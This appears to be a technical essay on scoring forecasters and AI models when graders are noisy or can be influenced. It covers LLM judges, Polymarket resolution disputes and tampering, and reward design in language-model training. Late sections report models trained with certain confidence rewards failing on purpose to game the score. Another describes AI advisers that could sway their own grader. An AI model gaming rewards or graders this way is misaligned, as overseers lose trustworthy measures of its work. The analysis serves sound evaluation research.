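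Suppose a forecaster reports 0.9 under the Brier loss, with the same grader as before. With a perfect grader, the loss would be 0.01 for a yes and 0.81 for a no. The surrogate loss is (0.95 × 0.01 − 0.15 × 0.81)/0.8 = −0.14 after a recorded yes and (0.85 × 0.81 − 0.05 × 0.01)/0.8 = 0.86 after a recorded no. If the true answer is yes, the average surrogate loss is 0.85 × (−0.14) + 0.15 × 0.86 = 0.01. If it is no, the average is 0.05 × (−0.14) + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.81. The negative loss after a recorded yes offsets the high loss the forecaster gets when the grader records a true yes as a no.

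### Why unreliable graders make payments volatile

The two surrogate scores differ by (S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)) / J, so when J is close to 0, a single verdict can change the score by a very large amount. The table assumes a forecaster who believes and reports 0.9, and a grader who misrecords yes and no outcomes at the same rate.

| Error rate in each direction | J | Loss if recorded yes | Loss if recorded no | Standard deviation | Questions needed to estimate the average loss to within a standard error of 0.01 |
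|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 580 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 1,480 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −0.59 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 8,980 |
| 45% | 0.1 | −3.59 | 4.41 | 3.99 | 159,000 |

The average loss is 0.09 in every row. Large swings in the loss cause the same problem as they do with rare spot checks, because forecasters may be risk-averse or unable to pay the penalties.

A second method, which *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* calls forward correction, avoids the swings by adjusting the report instead of the score. The forecaster reports q, and the scorer converts it to e0 + J · q, then uses an ordinary proper rule to score the converted number against the recorded outcome. The best converted number is e0 + J · p, so the best report is p. A report of 0.9 becomes 0.77, for a loss of 0.053 after a recorded yes or 0.593 after a recorded no.

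However, forward correction weakens the incentive to report honestly. Misstating a belief by 0.1 normally adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, but with forward correction it adds only 0.0064 when J is 0.8 and 0.0001 when J is 0.1. The average score also depends on the grader, even after correction. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that only the best prediction is the same as with clean labels. An honest forecaster who believes 0.9 expects a loss of 0.177 from the example grader but 0.09 from a perfect one.

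The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) distinguishes scores that are proper despite the noise from scores that are also unbiased, meaning their expected value is the same as without noise. Only unbiased scores allow a fair ranking of forecasters whose outcomes came from graders of different quality. Surrogate scores are unbiased, but forward-corrected scores are not. Weather forecasters face the same choice because their instruments are imperfect, and *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses error-corrected scores that Ferro proposed for them in 2017.

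### When the assumed error rates are wrong

The surrogate score needs the true error rates. If the scorer assumes a0 and a1 instead, the best report is

(e0 + J · p − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Suppose the true rates are still 0.05 and 0.15 and the forecaster believes 0.9. A scorer who thinks the grader misses only 5% of yeses corrects too little, and the best report is 0.80. A scorer who thinks it misses 25% corrects too much, and anyone who believes more than 0.875 does best by claiming certainty. With a logarithmic score, overcorrection is worse still, because the expected reward for such a forecaster grows without limit as the report approaches 1.

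Error rates can also differ between questions. Suppose half of a site's questions are easy and half are hard, with error rates in each direction of 2% and 38% respectively. The scorer uses the 20% average for every question.

| Real probability | Best report on an easy question | Best report on a hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
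| 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 |

The single correction rewards exaggeration on easy questions and excessive caution on hard ones. Checking the overall average can miss both, since reports of 0.82 and 0.58 still average 0.70. The problem arises only if forecasters can tell easy questions from hard ones. Otherwise, the average error rates are the right ones to use.

A real grader's accuracy can vary this much between kinds of question. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether answers were accurate. With a basic prompt, they were correct on about 98% of items in a "nearly agree" category but only 62% of ambiguous ones. Their overall accuracy was 96.6%, so a scorer who knew only that figure would have applied almost no correction to the ambiguous items. The natural fix is to estimate separate error rates for each group of questions, which requires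 auditing each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that does this.

Given the true answer, the errors must also be unrelated to the forecaster's information. Suppose a forecaster knows that the grader relies on a newspaper that has just published a false story. The forecaster gives the event a 10% chance but expects the grader to record a yes with 80% probability. Under the surrogate score, its best report is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.8, or 0.94. This happens even though the forecaster didn't cause the mistake, because it knows more about the grader's likely error than it could learn from the two average rates.

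### Models trained on wrong labels become underconfident

The formula also implies that if training on faulty labels pushes a model's probabilities toward the recorded frequencies, the model's confidence should fall even on questions it answers correctly.

Khan and Misri (November 2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this by deliberately corrupting training labels. Their model, Laya, reads a short message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. They trained it on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled. In some runs they replaced a share of these labels with other options chosen at random, which they call symmetric noise. They left the labels on the 1,065 test questions unchanged.

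| Training labels corrupted | Test accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy, in points | Mean confidence | Mean confidence predicted by the noise formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 93.5% | |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 | 82.1% | about 85% |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 | 71.2% | about 76% |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 | 53.8% | about 58% |

The model went from overconfident to severely underconfident. The last column starts from the clean model's average confidence and applies the formula for several options. If a share e of the labels changes at random to another of the k options, a confidence of c becomes (1 − e) · c + e · (1 − c)/(k − 1). The formula accounts for most of the drop, though measured confidence was 3 to 5 points lower than it predicts.

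Khan and Misri caution that two mechanisms could have lowered the model's confidence, and no run separated them. The model was trained on the wrong labels, and the training software also used some of the corrupted examples to adjust how extreme the model's final probabilities should be. They also ran each noise level only once, on artificial data, though all four noisy runs ended underconfident. The fourth run replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong option that clean models most often confused with the right one. This lowered accuracy to 79.4%, further than random replacement did, but left a smaller confidence gap of −7.2 points.

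Someone looking only at common summary figures could easily miss that the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy had reversed direction at 10% noise. Accuracy was almost the same as without noise. The expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gap and ignores its direction, was 6.4%, compared with 7.0% for the clean models.

Wrong labels can also make a model answer fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a system that uses labeled examples to decide when a language model is reliable enough to respond. Flipping 10% of those labels at random cut the share of questions it answered from 85% to 8.5%. The paper describes this as a safe way to fail, but that depends on the kind of error. Random flips make many right answers look wrong. A lenient grader would push the system toward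 answering too often, because it marks some wrong answers as right.

### Calibration measured against noisy labels

Random grading errors can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 90% chance, the example grader records only 77% of them as having happened, so the forecaster appears overconfident by 13 points. Scoring more questions makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

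The correction uses the same formula that recovers a belief from a report. The scorer groups the forecasts near 0.9, takes the share that the grader recorded as yes, subtracts e0 and divides by J. Here (0.77 − 0.05)/0.8 gives 0.90, so the forecaster is calibrated. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that an estimate of the average error within each group is enough, which is much easier to obtain than knowledge of which labels are wrong.

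Developers often recalibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that this can make calibration worse when the labels contain errors. They trained standard classifiers on four datasets with the original labels, then recalibrated them using labels from simulated annotators who made mistakes. On mortgage data, the calibration error against the original labels started at 6.4%. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, raised the error to 15.3% with the noisy labels but lowered it to 4.4% with corrected labels. A more flexible method that adjusts each range of probabilities separately reached 11.4% without the correction and 0.8% with it.

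The correction did not always help. On one medical dataset, corrected temperature scaling raised the error from 10.7% to 12.1%, though the more flexible method lowered it to 2.4%.

Hanada and Futami also tried photographs labeled by people, whose mistakes might not have been random. Recalibrating to these human labels reduced the calibration error measured against them from 2.8% to 0.5%, but increased the calibration error measured against the reference labels. A developer with only the human labels would have seen an improvement. The corrected estimate, which also used only the human labels, tracked the real change.

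### Measured accuracy and a small set of trusted labels

Developers now routinely use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. As before, the share of answers that the judge marks right is e0 + J × the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The average score is correct only when the true accuracy is 75%. A true lead of 10 points between two models shrinks to 6 on average.

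To correct the score, people label a small set of answers that the judge has also graded, which gives estimates of e0 and J. The corrected accuracy is (measured accuracy − e0) / J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The corrected figure can be uncertain. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the judge then scores a model at 70% on a practically unlimited number of other answers. The corrected accuracy is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 17 points wide, because 200 labels give only rough estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide.

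If the judge is weak, ignoring its verdicts and using only the human labels can work better. When the judge's two error rates are equal, their result implies that this correction can beat human labels alone only if J is above about 0.71, which means an error rate below 15%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was reliable enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was reliable enough on an easier benchmark.

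*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which measures how far the judge overrates or underrates the model on the trusted answers and corrects the judge's score on the large set by that amount. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, assuming a true accuracy of two-thirds, 200 randomly chosen trusted labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

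| Method | Standard error of the estimated accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.6 |

The more precise methods require the trusted answers to be representative of the rest. Suppose the model is right on two-thirds of the large set but only half of the trusted set, and the judge overrates it by about 3 points on the large set and 10 points on the trusted set. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points from the judge's 70% on the large set and gets 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 67%, because it only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

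### When the judge treats models differently

That requirement can fail badly when developers compare models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, too low to distinguish reliably from zero. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

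| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate trusted sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order. The shared correction should have removed this error but more than doubled it, because dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33. Using separate error rates avoided false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. The tuned method found the right winner but overstated its lead threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before relying on any corrected comparison, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs between models.

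A judge's error rates can also change with its instructions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) made judges less reliable on purpose by removing the reference answer from the prompt, so they had to solve each problem themselves. A correction based on trusted labels from one setup may therefore be wrong in another.

Hanada and Futami's method can estimate error rates without trusted labels, using the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators. It assumes that, given the true answer, annotators make mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, they would always agree and appear to make none.

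Language models often share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. They too recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can be used to measure how accurate the judges are and identify the mistakes they share.

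## When the forecaster can influence the verdict

The corrections for random error assume that forecasters neither cause the grader's mistakes nor predict them. Suppose a forecasting site asks whether a minister will offer to resign this year, and settles the question by checking a named news agency. A forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of an offer. Such offers often stay private, so the forecaster expects the agency to report a real one only half the time. The agency never reports an offer that didn't happen. The forecaster's probability that the site will record a yes is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and reporting 0.45 gives the best expected score under any strictly proper rule.

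This forecaster has done nothing wrong and has no contact with the agency. A forecaster with the right contacts could do even better by getting the agency to drop the story or talking the minister out of the offer.

| What the forecaster does | Report | Chance of an offer | Chance of a recorded yes | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the real probability | 0.90 | 90% | 45% | 0.45 |
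| Predicts the agency | 0.45 | 90% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Gets the agency to drop the story | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Talks the minister out of it | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last two tactics earn the same perfect score but require different defenses. If the agency drops a true story, a more thorough grader could correct the record, but better grading can't help if the minister never makes the offer, because the record is already right.

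### Predicting the grader

A scorer who knows that the agency misses half of all offers can divide the forecast of 0.45 by 0.5 to recover 0.90. A reader who doesn't know this will think an offer is less likely than not. The site could ask "Will the agency report an offer?", which would make 0.45 an honest answer, but most readers want to know about the minister.

Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid, because every question needs a practical test for what counts as a yes. In December 2026, traders on Polymarket were disputing a contract about the bitcoin of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, the outcome depends on activity in wallets that the analytics firm Arkham identifies as Nakamoto's. A trader who is sure that Nakamoto has moved some coins must still consider whether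 Arkham has identified the right wallets. Challengers had objected to two proposed yes resolutions, so traders also had to predict how the dispute would end.

### How much influence honesty can survive

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much influence over the grader a scheme for paying advisers can tolerate. For example, several AI agents might propose ways to migrate a company's software, and the company hires one and later pays it according to how well the job went. The proposals should influence which agent the company hires, but not the label, which is the recorded verdict that determines the agent's pay. If one language model reads the proposals, picks a winner and then judges the finished work, a persuasive proposal can also improve its author's grade. Della Penna would base the grade on something the adviser can't change, such as hidden tests or a later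 audit.

Two quantities determine how much harm the remaining influence can do:

- Leakage, written ε, compares the label the scheme actually uses with a reference label that the adviser's report cannot directly affect. For a yes/no label, it is the largest difference between their probabilities of yes, whatever the adviser reports, with the decision and all other information held fixed.
- Label sensitivity, written L, is the most that an adviser's expected pay can change per unit of difference between the labels' probabilities. If pay always stays within a fixed range, L is at most the width of that range. It is 1 for the Brier score. The logarithmic score has no finite L unless the scorer limits the penalty.

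Suppose an honest report would earn more than a particular lie under the reference label. Della Penna proves that using the actual label reduces this advantage by at most 2Lε, because the honest report can earn up to Lε less than under the reference label and the lie up to Lε more.

A simple case shows that the bound is tight. An adviser says yes or no and earns one point if the label agrees. The reference label is a fair coin flip, so both answers earn 0.5 on average. Suppose the actual evaluator records yes 60% of the time, whatever the adviser says. Leakage is then 0.1, and saying yes earns 0.6 on average while saying no earns 0.4. The difference of 0.2 equals the bound, 2Lε. If the evaluator favors yes only after the adviser says yes, saying no still earns 0.5 and the difference is 0.1. Leakage therefore includes both bias that the adviser only predicts and bias that the adviser's answer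 causes.

Influence over the verdict improves a forecaster's expected Brier score least when the event is a toss-up, as is also true of published forecasts that change the event. A forecaster who raises the chance of a recorded yes by 10 percentage points and reports the new chance lowers their expected loss by 0.01 if the chance started at 50%, but by 0.07 if it started at 80%.

For probability forecasts, the bound limits the size of beneficial misreports but doesn't rule them out. The expected penalty for a misreport of size d is only d² under the Brier score, so even slight leakage can make a tiny misreport worthwhile. The bound guarantees that a misreport brings no benefit only if d² is more than 2ε, which for a leakage of 0.02 means a misreport of more than 0.2. Full honesty is easier to guarantee when the adviser chooses between a few distinct answers, such as which vendor to hire,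 because every lie then carries a substantial penalty.

### Why higher stakes can't fix a captured evaluator

Advisers may also care about the decision itself. A vendor wants to win the contract, for example. Let m be the smallest advantage of honesty over any lie under the reference label, and D the most that the adviser could gain by steering the decision. Honesty is still best if

m > D + 2Lε.

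Multiplying all payments by c multiplies m and L by c but leaves D unchanged, so the condition becomes c · (m − 2Lε) > D. Suppose m is 0.3, L is 1 and D is 1. With a leakage of 0.05, honesty is best once the company pays more than five times as much. With a leakage of 0.2, m − 2Lε is negative, so no payment is large enough to guarantee honesty. Higher pay can even make things worse. With the evaluator that leans toward yes, saying yes earns 0.2 points more than saying no, and multiplying the payments by ten raises the difference to 2 points.

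A company in this position can instead use the reference label some of the time. If a random draw selects the reference label with probability a, leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. To guarantee honesty, a must be more than

1 − (m − D)/(2Lε).

With an m of 0.3, a leakage of 0.2 and no outside interest in the decision, the company has to use the reference label in just over a quarter of cases. If an ordinary verdict costs $5 and a reference verdict costs $100, the average cost is about $29 per case. Using the reference label less often still reduces the leakage, but not by enough for the guarantee to hold. The adviser is paid on a verdict in every case, so the company doesn't need to multiply the payments as it would with the spot checks described earlier. The random draw that selects the verdict must still be independent of the adviser's report.

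If a scheme has no natural reference label, the operator can construct one by running the same evaluator on a report drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Della Penna proves that the leakage relative to this label is at most twice the lowest leakage that any reference label could give. To estimate leakage, a tester can change only the adviser's report and see how often the verdict changes. Such tests can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because an untested report might have more influence. Adding randomness to the evaluator can guarantee a limit on leakage. If no change in the report can multiply the probability of any verdict by more than 1.1, leakage is at most 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. But this noise also makes honest work harder to recognize, which lowers m.

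### Arbiters who may trade

Decentralized prediction markets have no central authority to record the outcome, so some rely on a vote by arbiters who may have bet on that outcome. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) designs a market that can keep such arbiters honest. Each contract pays a dollar times the share of arbiters who vote yes, so it pays 80 cents if 8 out of 10 do. Traders are therefore explicitly predicting how the arbiters will vote.

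This payout rule limits the gain from a dishonest vote. With m arbiters, one vote changes the value of a contract by 1/m dollars, whereas under majority rule a deciding vote could change it by a full dollar.

An arbiter who holds n contracts and sees evidence for no can still gain n/m dollars by voting yes. To outweigh this gain, the market pays each arbiter for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. Let μ1 be the probability that the colleague saw evidence for yes if the arbiter did too, and μ0 the same probability if the arbiter saw evidence for no. Let M be the midpoint of μ1 and μ0. The arbiter receives k · M if both vote no, k · (1 − M) if both vote yes, and nothing if they disagree.

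If the other arbiters are honest, one who saw evidence for no expects (1 − μ0) · k · M from voting no and μ0 · k · (1 − M) from voting yes. The difference is k · (M − μ0). This equals kδ/2, where δ is μ1 − μ0, a measure of how strongly one arbiter's evidence predicts another's. Honesty is therefore best if kδ/2 is at least n/m, or

k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

The same condition applies to an arbiter who has bet on no. With ten arbiters, a δ of 0.8 and a holding of 100 contracts, an arbiter gains $10 by voting falsely, so k must be at least $25. Paying all ten arbiters then costs at most $250. Adding arbiters doesn't change this maximum, because each has less influence and so needs a proportionally smaller payment.

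Freeman and colleagues use the midpoint because the more obvious choice, the market's closing price, can give some arbiters almost no incentive to vote honestly. In their example, arbiters check news sources to see which candidate leads in the polls. Some sources always favor one party, so even an arbiter who sees the Democrat ahead expects only 90% of other arbiters to see the same. If the closing price is 89 cents and M is set to 0.89, this arbiter expects to gain only 0.01k by voting honestly. An arbiter who sees the opposite might expect just 10% of the others to see the Democrat ahead, and would expect to gain 0.79k by voting honestly. If M is set to the midpoint, 0.5, both expect to gain 0.4k.

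A trading fee can cover the payments if no arbiter can risk more than a known budget. Suppose that budget is 0.1% of all the money traders have at risk. If arbiters always see the same evidence, the formula gives a fee of about 4.6% in the worst case, where an arbiter spends the whole budget at the lowest possible price. If the question is less clear and δ is only 0.3, the fee needed to keep arbiters honest rises to 8.5%.

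The arbiters must also be different people who vote without seeing each other's votes, and the operator must know μ1 and μ0. Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters only after trading closes, so that nobody can buy contracts in a market they know they will judge. Even then, honest voting is only one equilibrium, and arbiters might earn more by all voting the same way regardless of the evidence.

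### Disputes decided by token holders

Polymarket's system for settling disputes meets few of these conditions. Anyone who disagrees with a proposed resolution can challenge it, and after a second challenge the question goes to a vote of people who hold UMA, a separate cryptocurrency. According to *Strange Judges*, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens, most voters are anonymous, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. The penalty gives voters a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to vote, even when they believe the majority is wrong.

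In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of these voters. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. According to a summary on the brokerage site Webull, in nearly one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

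Polymarket told the *Journal* that only 0.2% of its contracts go to such a vote, but those contracts can involve a lot of money. According to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Outlook Money, votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 had a total trading volume of more than $1 billion, an average of over $4 million per contract.

Traders on Polymarket bet on whether Strategy, a company known for buying bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. The company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, but the market resolved no. On July 3, two traders who held yes contracts sued Polymarket in New York for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket,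 CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company's filing was the market's designated source.

These are allegations, and they don't show that anyone voted dishonestly. But if the complaint is right, traders could have correctly predicted both the sale and the content of the filing and still lost their money. According to its terms of use, Polymarket "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts."

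Another dispute arose in June 2026, when a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled after an interim agreement because its rules required the peace to be "permanent". Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the agreement might not qualify. Honest arbiters could disagree about whether it does, so δ would be low. A trader's forecast would depend on both the prospects for peace and how the voters would interpret "permanent".

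### Pressure on the sources

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* later put the figure at $23 million. Under Polymarket's rules, an intercepted missile didn't count as a strike, even if it caused damage, so people who had bet "no" wanted Fabian to write that interceptor fragments had caused the explosion.

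*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) reports that strangers asked Fabian for a correction and that someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian agreed to make one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Someone who claimed to stand to lose $900,000 then sent threats that mentioned Fabian's family and neighborhood. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes one of the messages, which its reporters reviewed.

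Fabian kept the report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. It didn't answer Fabian's question about whether it could take steps to prevent such interference.

French police investigated suspected tampering with a thermometer at the Charles de Gaulle Airport weather station, which Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's highest daily temperature. According to DL News, the station's readings jumped on the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, and quickly fell back. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass about 64°F and made a profit of $21,398, which implies a price of about half a cent per dollar of payout.

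The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. France's weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, with each day's total more than double the usual amount. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget. As of late April, the police were still investigating, and nobody had established who tampered with the sensor or how.

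Traders can sometimes change the fact that a contract measures, whereas heating a thermometer in Paris changes only the temperature reading. Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes, and settles them on the market price at the end. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 of these contracts, which found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the final seconds before settlement, followed by sharp reversals. A trader with a large enough bet could gain more from the contract than they lost by moving the price, and the recorded price would still be accurate.

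### Protecting the verdict

Precise criteria help most when honest people might disagree about what happened. A rule that defined "permanent" as having no expiry date might have avoided much of the argument over the Iran deal. Precision offers little protection against tampering, and can show a manipulator exactly what to target, such as the one thermometer whose reading settles the question. The rule about intercepted missiles was also fairly precise, but it made millions of dollars depend on a detail that few people had checked.

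Independent sources are a better defense against tampering. If Polymarket had used the median of three weather stations, someone would have had to heat at least two of them. Moving to Le Bourget still leaves a single sensor to attack. For bitcoin, an average over several minutes would force manipulators to hold the price up for longer, which costs more. News reports are harder to combine because outlets copy each other. India's *Economic Times* soon quoted Fabian's report, so a rule requiring two outlets might have counted the same evidence twice.

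Banning people with a stake from voting would directly address the conflict of interest in Polymarket's disputes. The *Journal* identified such voters in fewer than one in five disputes, so banning only them would leave most disputes unaffected. But the analysis may have missed some stakes, and an anonymous trader can vote from a second wallet. Della Penna makes the same point about advisers, since keeping an adviser's report from affecting their own label achieves little if they control other advisers too. Enforcing a ban would require voters to identify themselves. Polymarket's competitor Kalshi settles disputes internally, according to the summary on Webull. This avoids anonymous voters, but traders have to trust the exchange. Neither approach would have protected Fabian, because people can threaten a reporter without having a vote.

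Paying out by share of the vote, as Freeman and colleagues propose, would also reduce the value of a single deciding vote. It would help less if the holders of a few wallets acted together, because a group with half the votes could still change the value of every contract by 50 cents.

Appeals help if the people who hear them are harder to sway than those who made the first decision. On Polymarket, token holders make the final decision, so a trader who thinks they were wrong has to go to court. Appeals keep traders' money tied up for longer, and they depend on someone noticing a mistake and objecting. An exchange could catch some of the mistakes nobody objects to by sending a random 5% of its contracts to an outside panel, but by Della Penna's formula this would reduce leakage by only 5%. To deter manipulation with so few reviews, the exchange would need to punish those it caught, and the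 panel's disagreement with the original verdict wouldn't show that anyone had cheated.

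## Automated graders in language-model training

A language model in training influences its grader in a way that few human forecasters can, because the grader reads what the model wrote and training strengthens whatever kind of writing the grader accepts. If the model happens to produce wrong answers that the grader marks as right, training can strengthen those too.

### Paying for a right answer and an honest confidence

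Damani and colleagues have a model give an answer and a confidence q. They pay 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtract the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state p, the probability that it is right, which gives an expected reward of p². The same is true of the reward that Wu and colleagues derived from thresholds for saying "I don't know", because the two rewards are identical.

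Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Some runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. Other runs used 15,000 mathematics problems.

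| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
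| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model in the first row was wrong on 37% of the questions, so its calibration error is what it would have scored by claiming to be certain every time. The confidence reward removed almost all of this overconfidence on HotpotQA and about half of it on unfamiliar datasets. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the model trained only on correctness to analyze its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it requires running a second large model.

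A later comparison was less favorable. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, three times with each reward. Adding the confidence term lowered calibration error from 0.199 to 0.159 in mathematics and from 0.182 to 0.075 in programming. But accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in mathematics and from 58.1% to 55.3% in programming. Each drop is a little under two standard errors, so neither is conclusive on its own.

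Fan and colleagues also found that the models used only a handful of different numbers for their confidence, and often gave the same number to right and wrong answers. A user who wanted to discard doubtful answers had 12 to 15 possible cutoffs. Their alternative takes the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which can have any value between 0 and 1, and it offered hundreds of cutoffs. Reinforcement learning can also only reward confidence values that the model already produces, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of supervised training beforehand to change those values.

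### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the Brier penalty on four datasets, and its accuracy fell to practically zero on all of them.

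Giving 1 point for a correct answer but doubling the Brier penalty is also unsafe. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores zero, so the model does better by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. If the logarithmic score replaces the doubled Brier penalty, this happens when p is below about 0.65. The table shows the results on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

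| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
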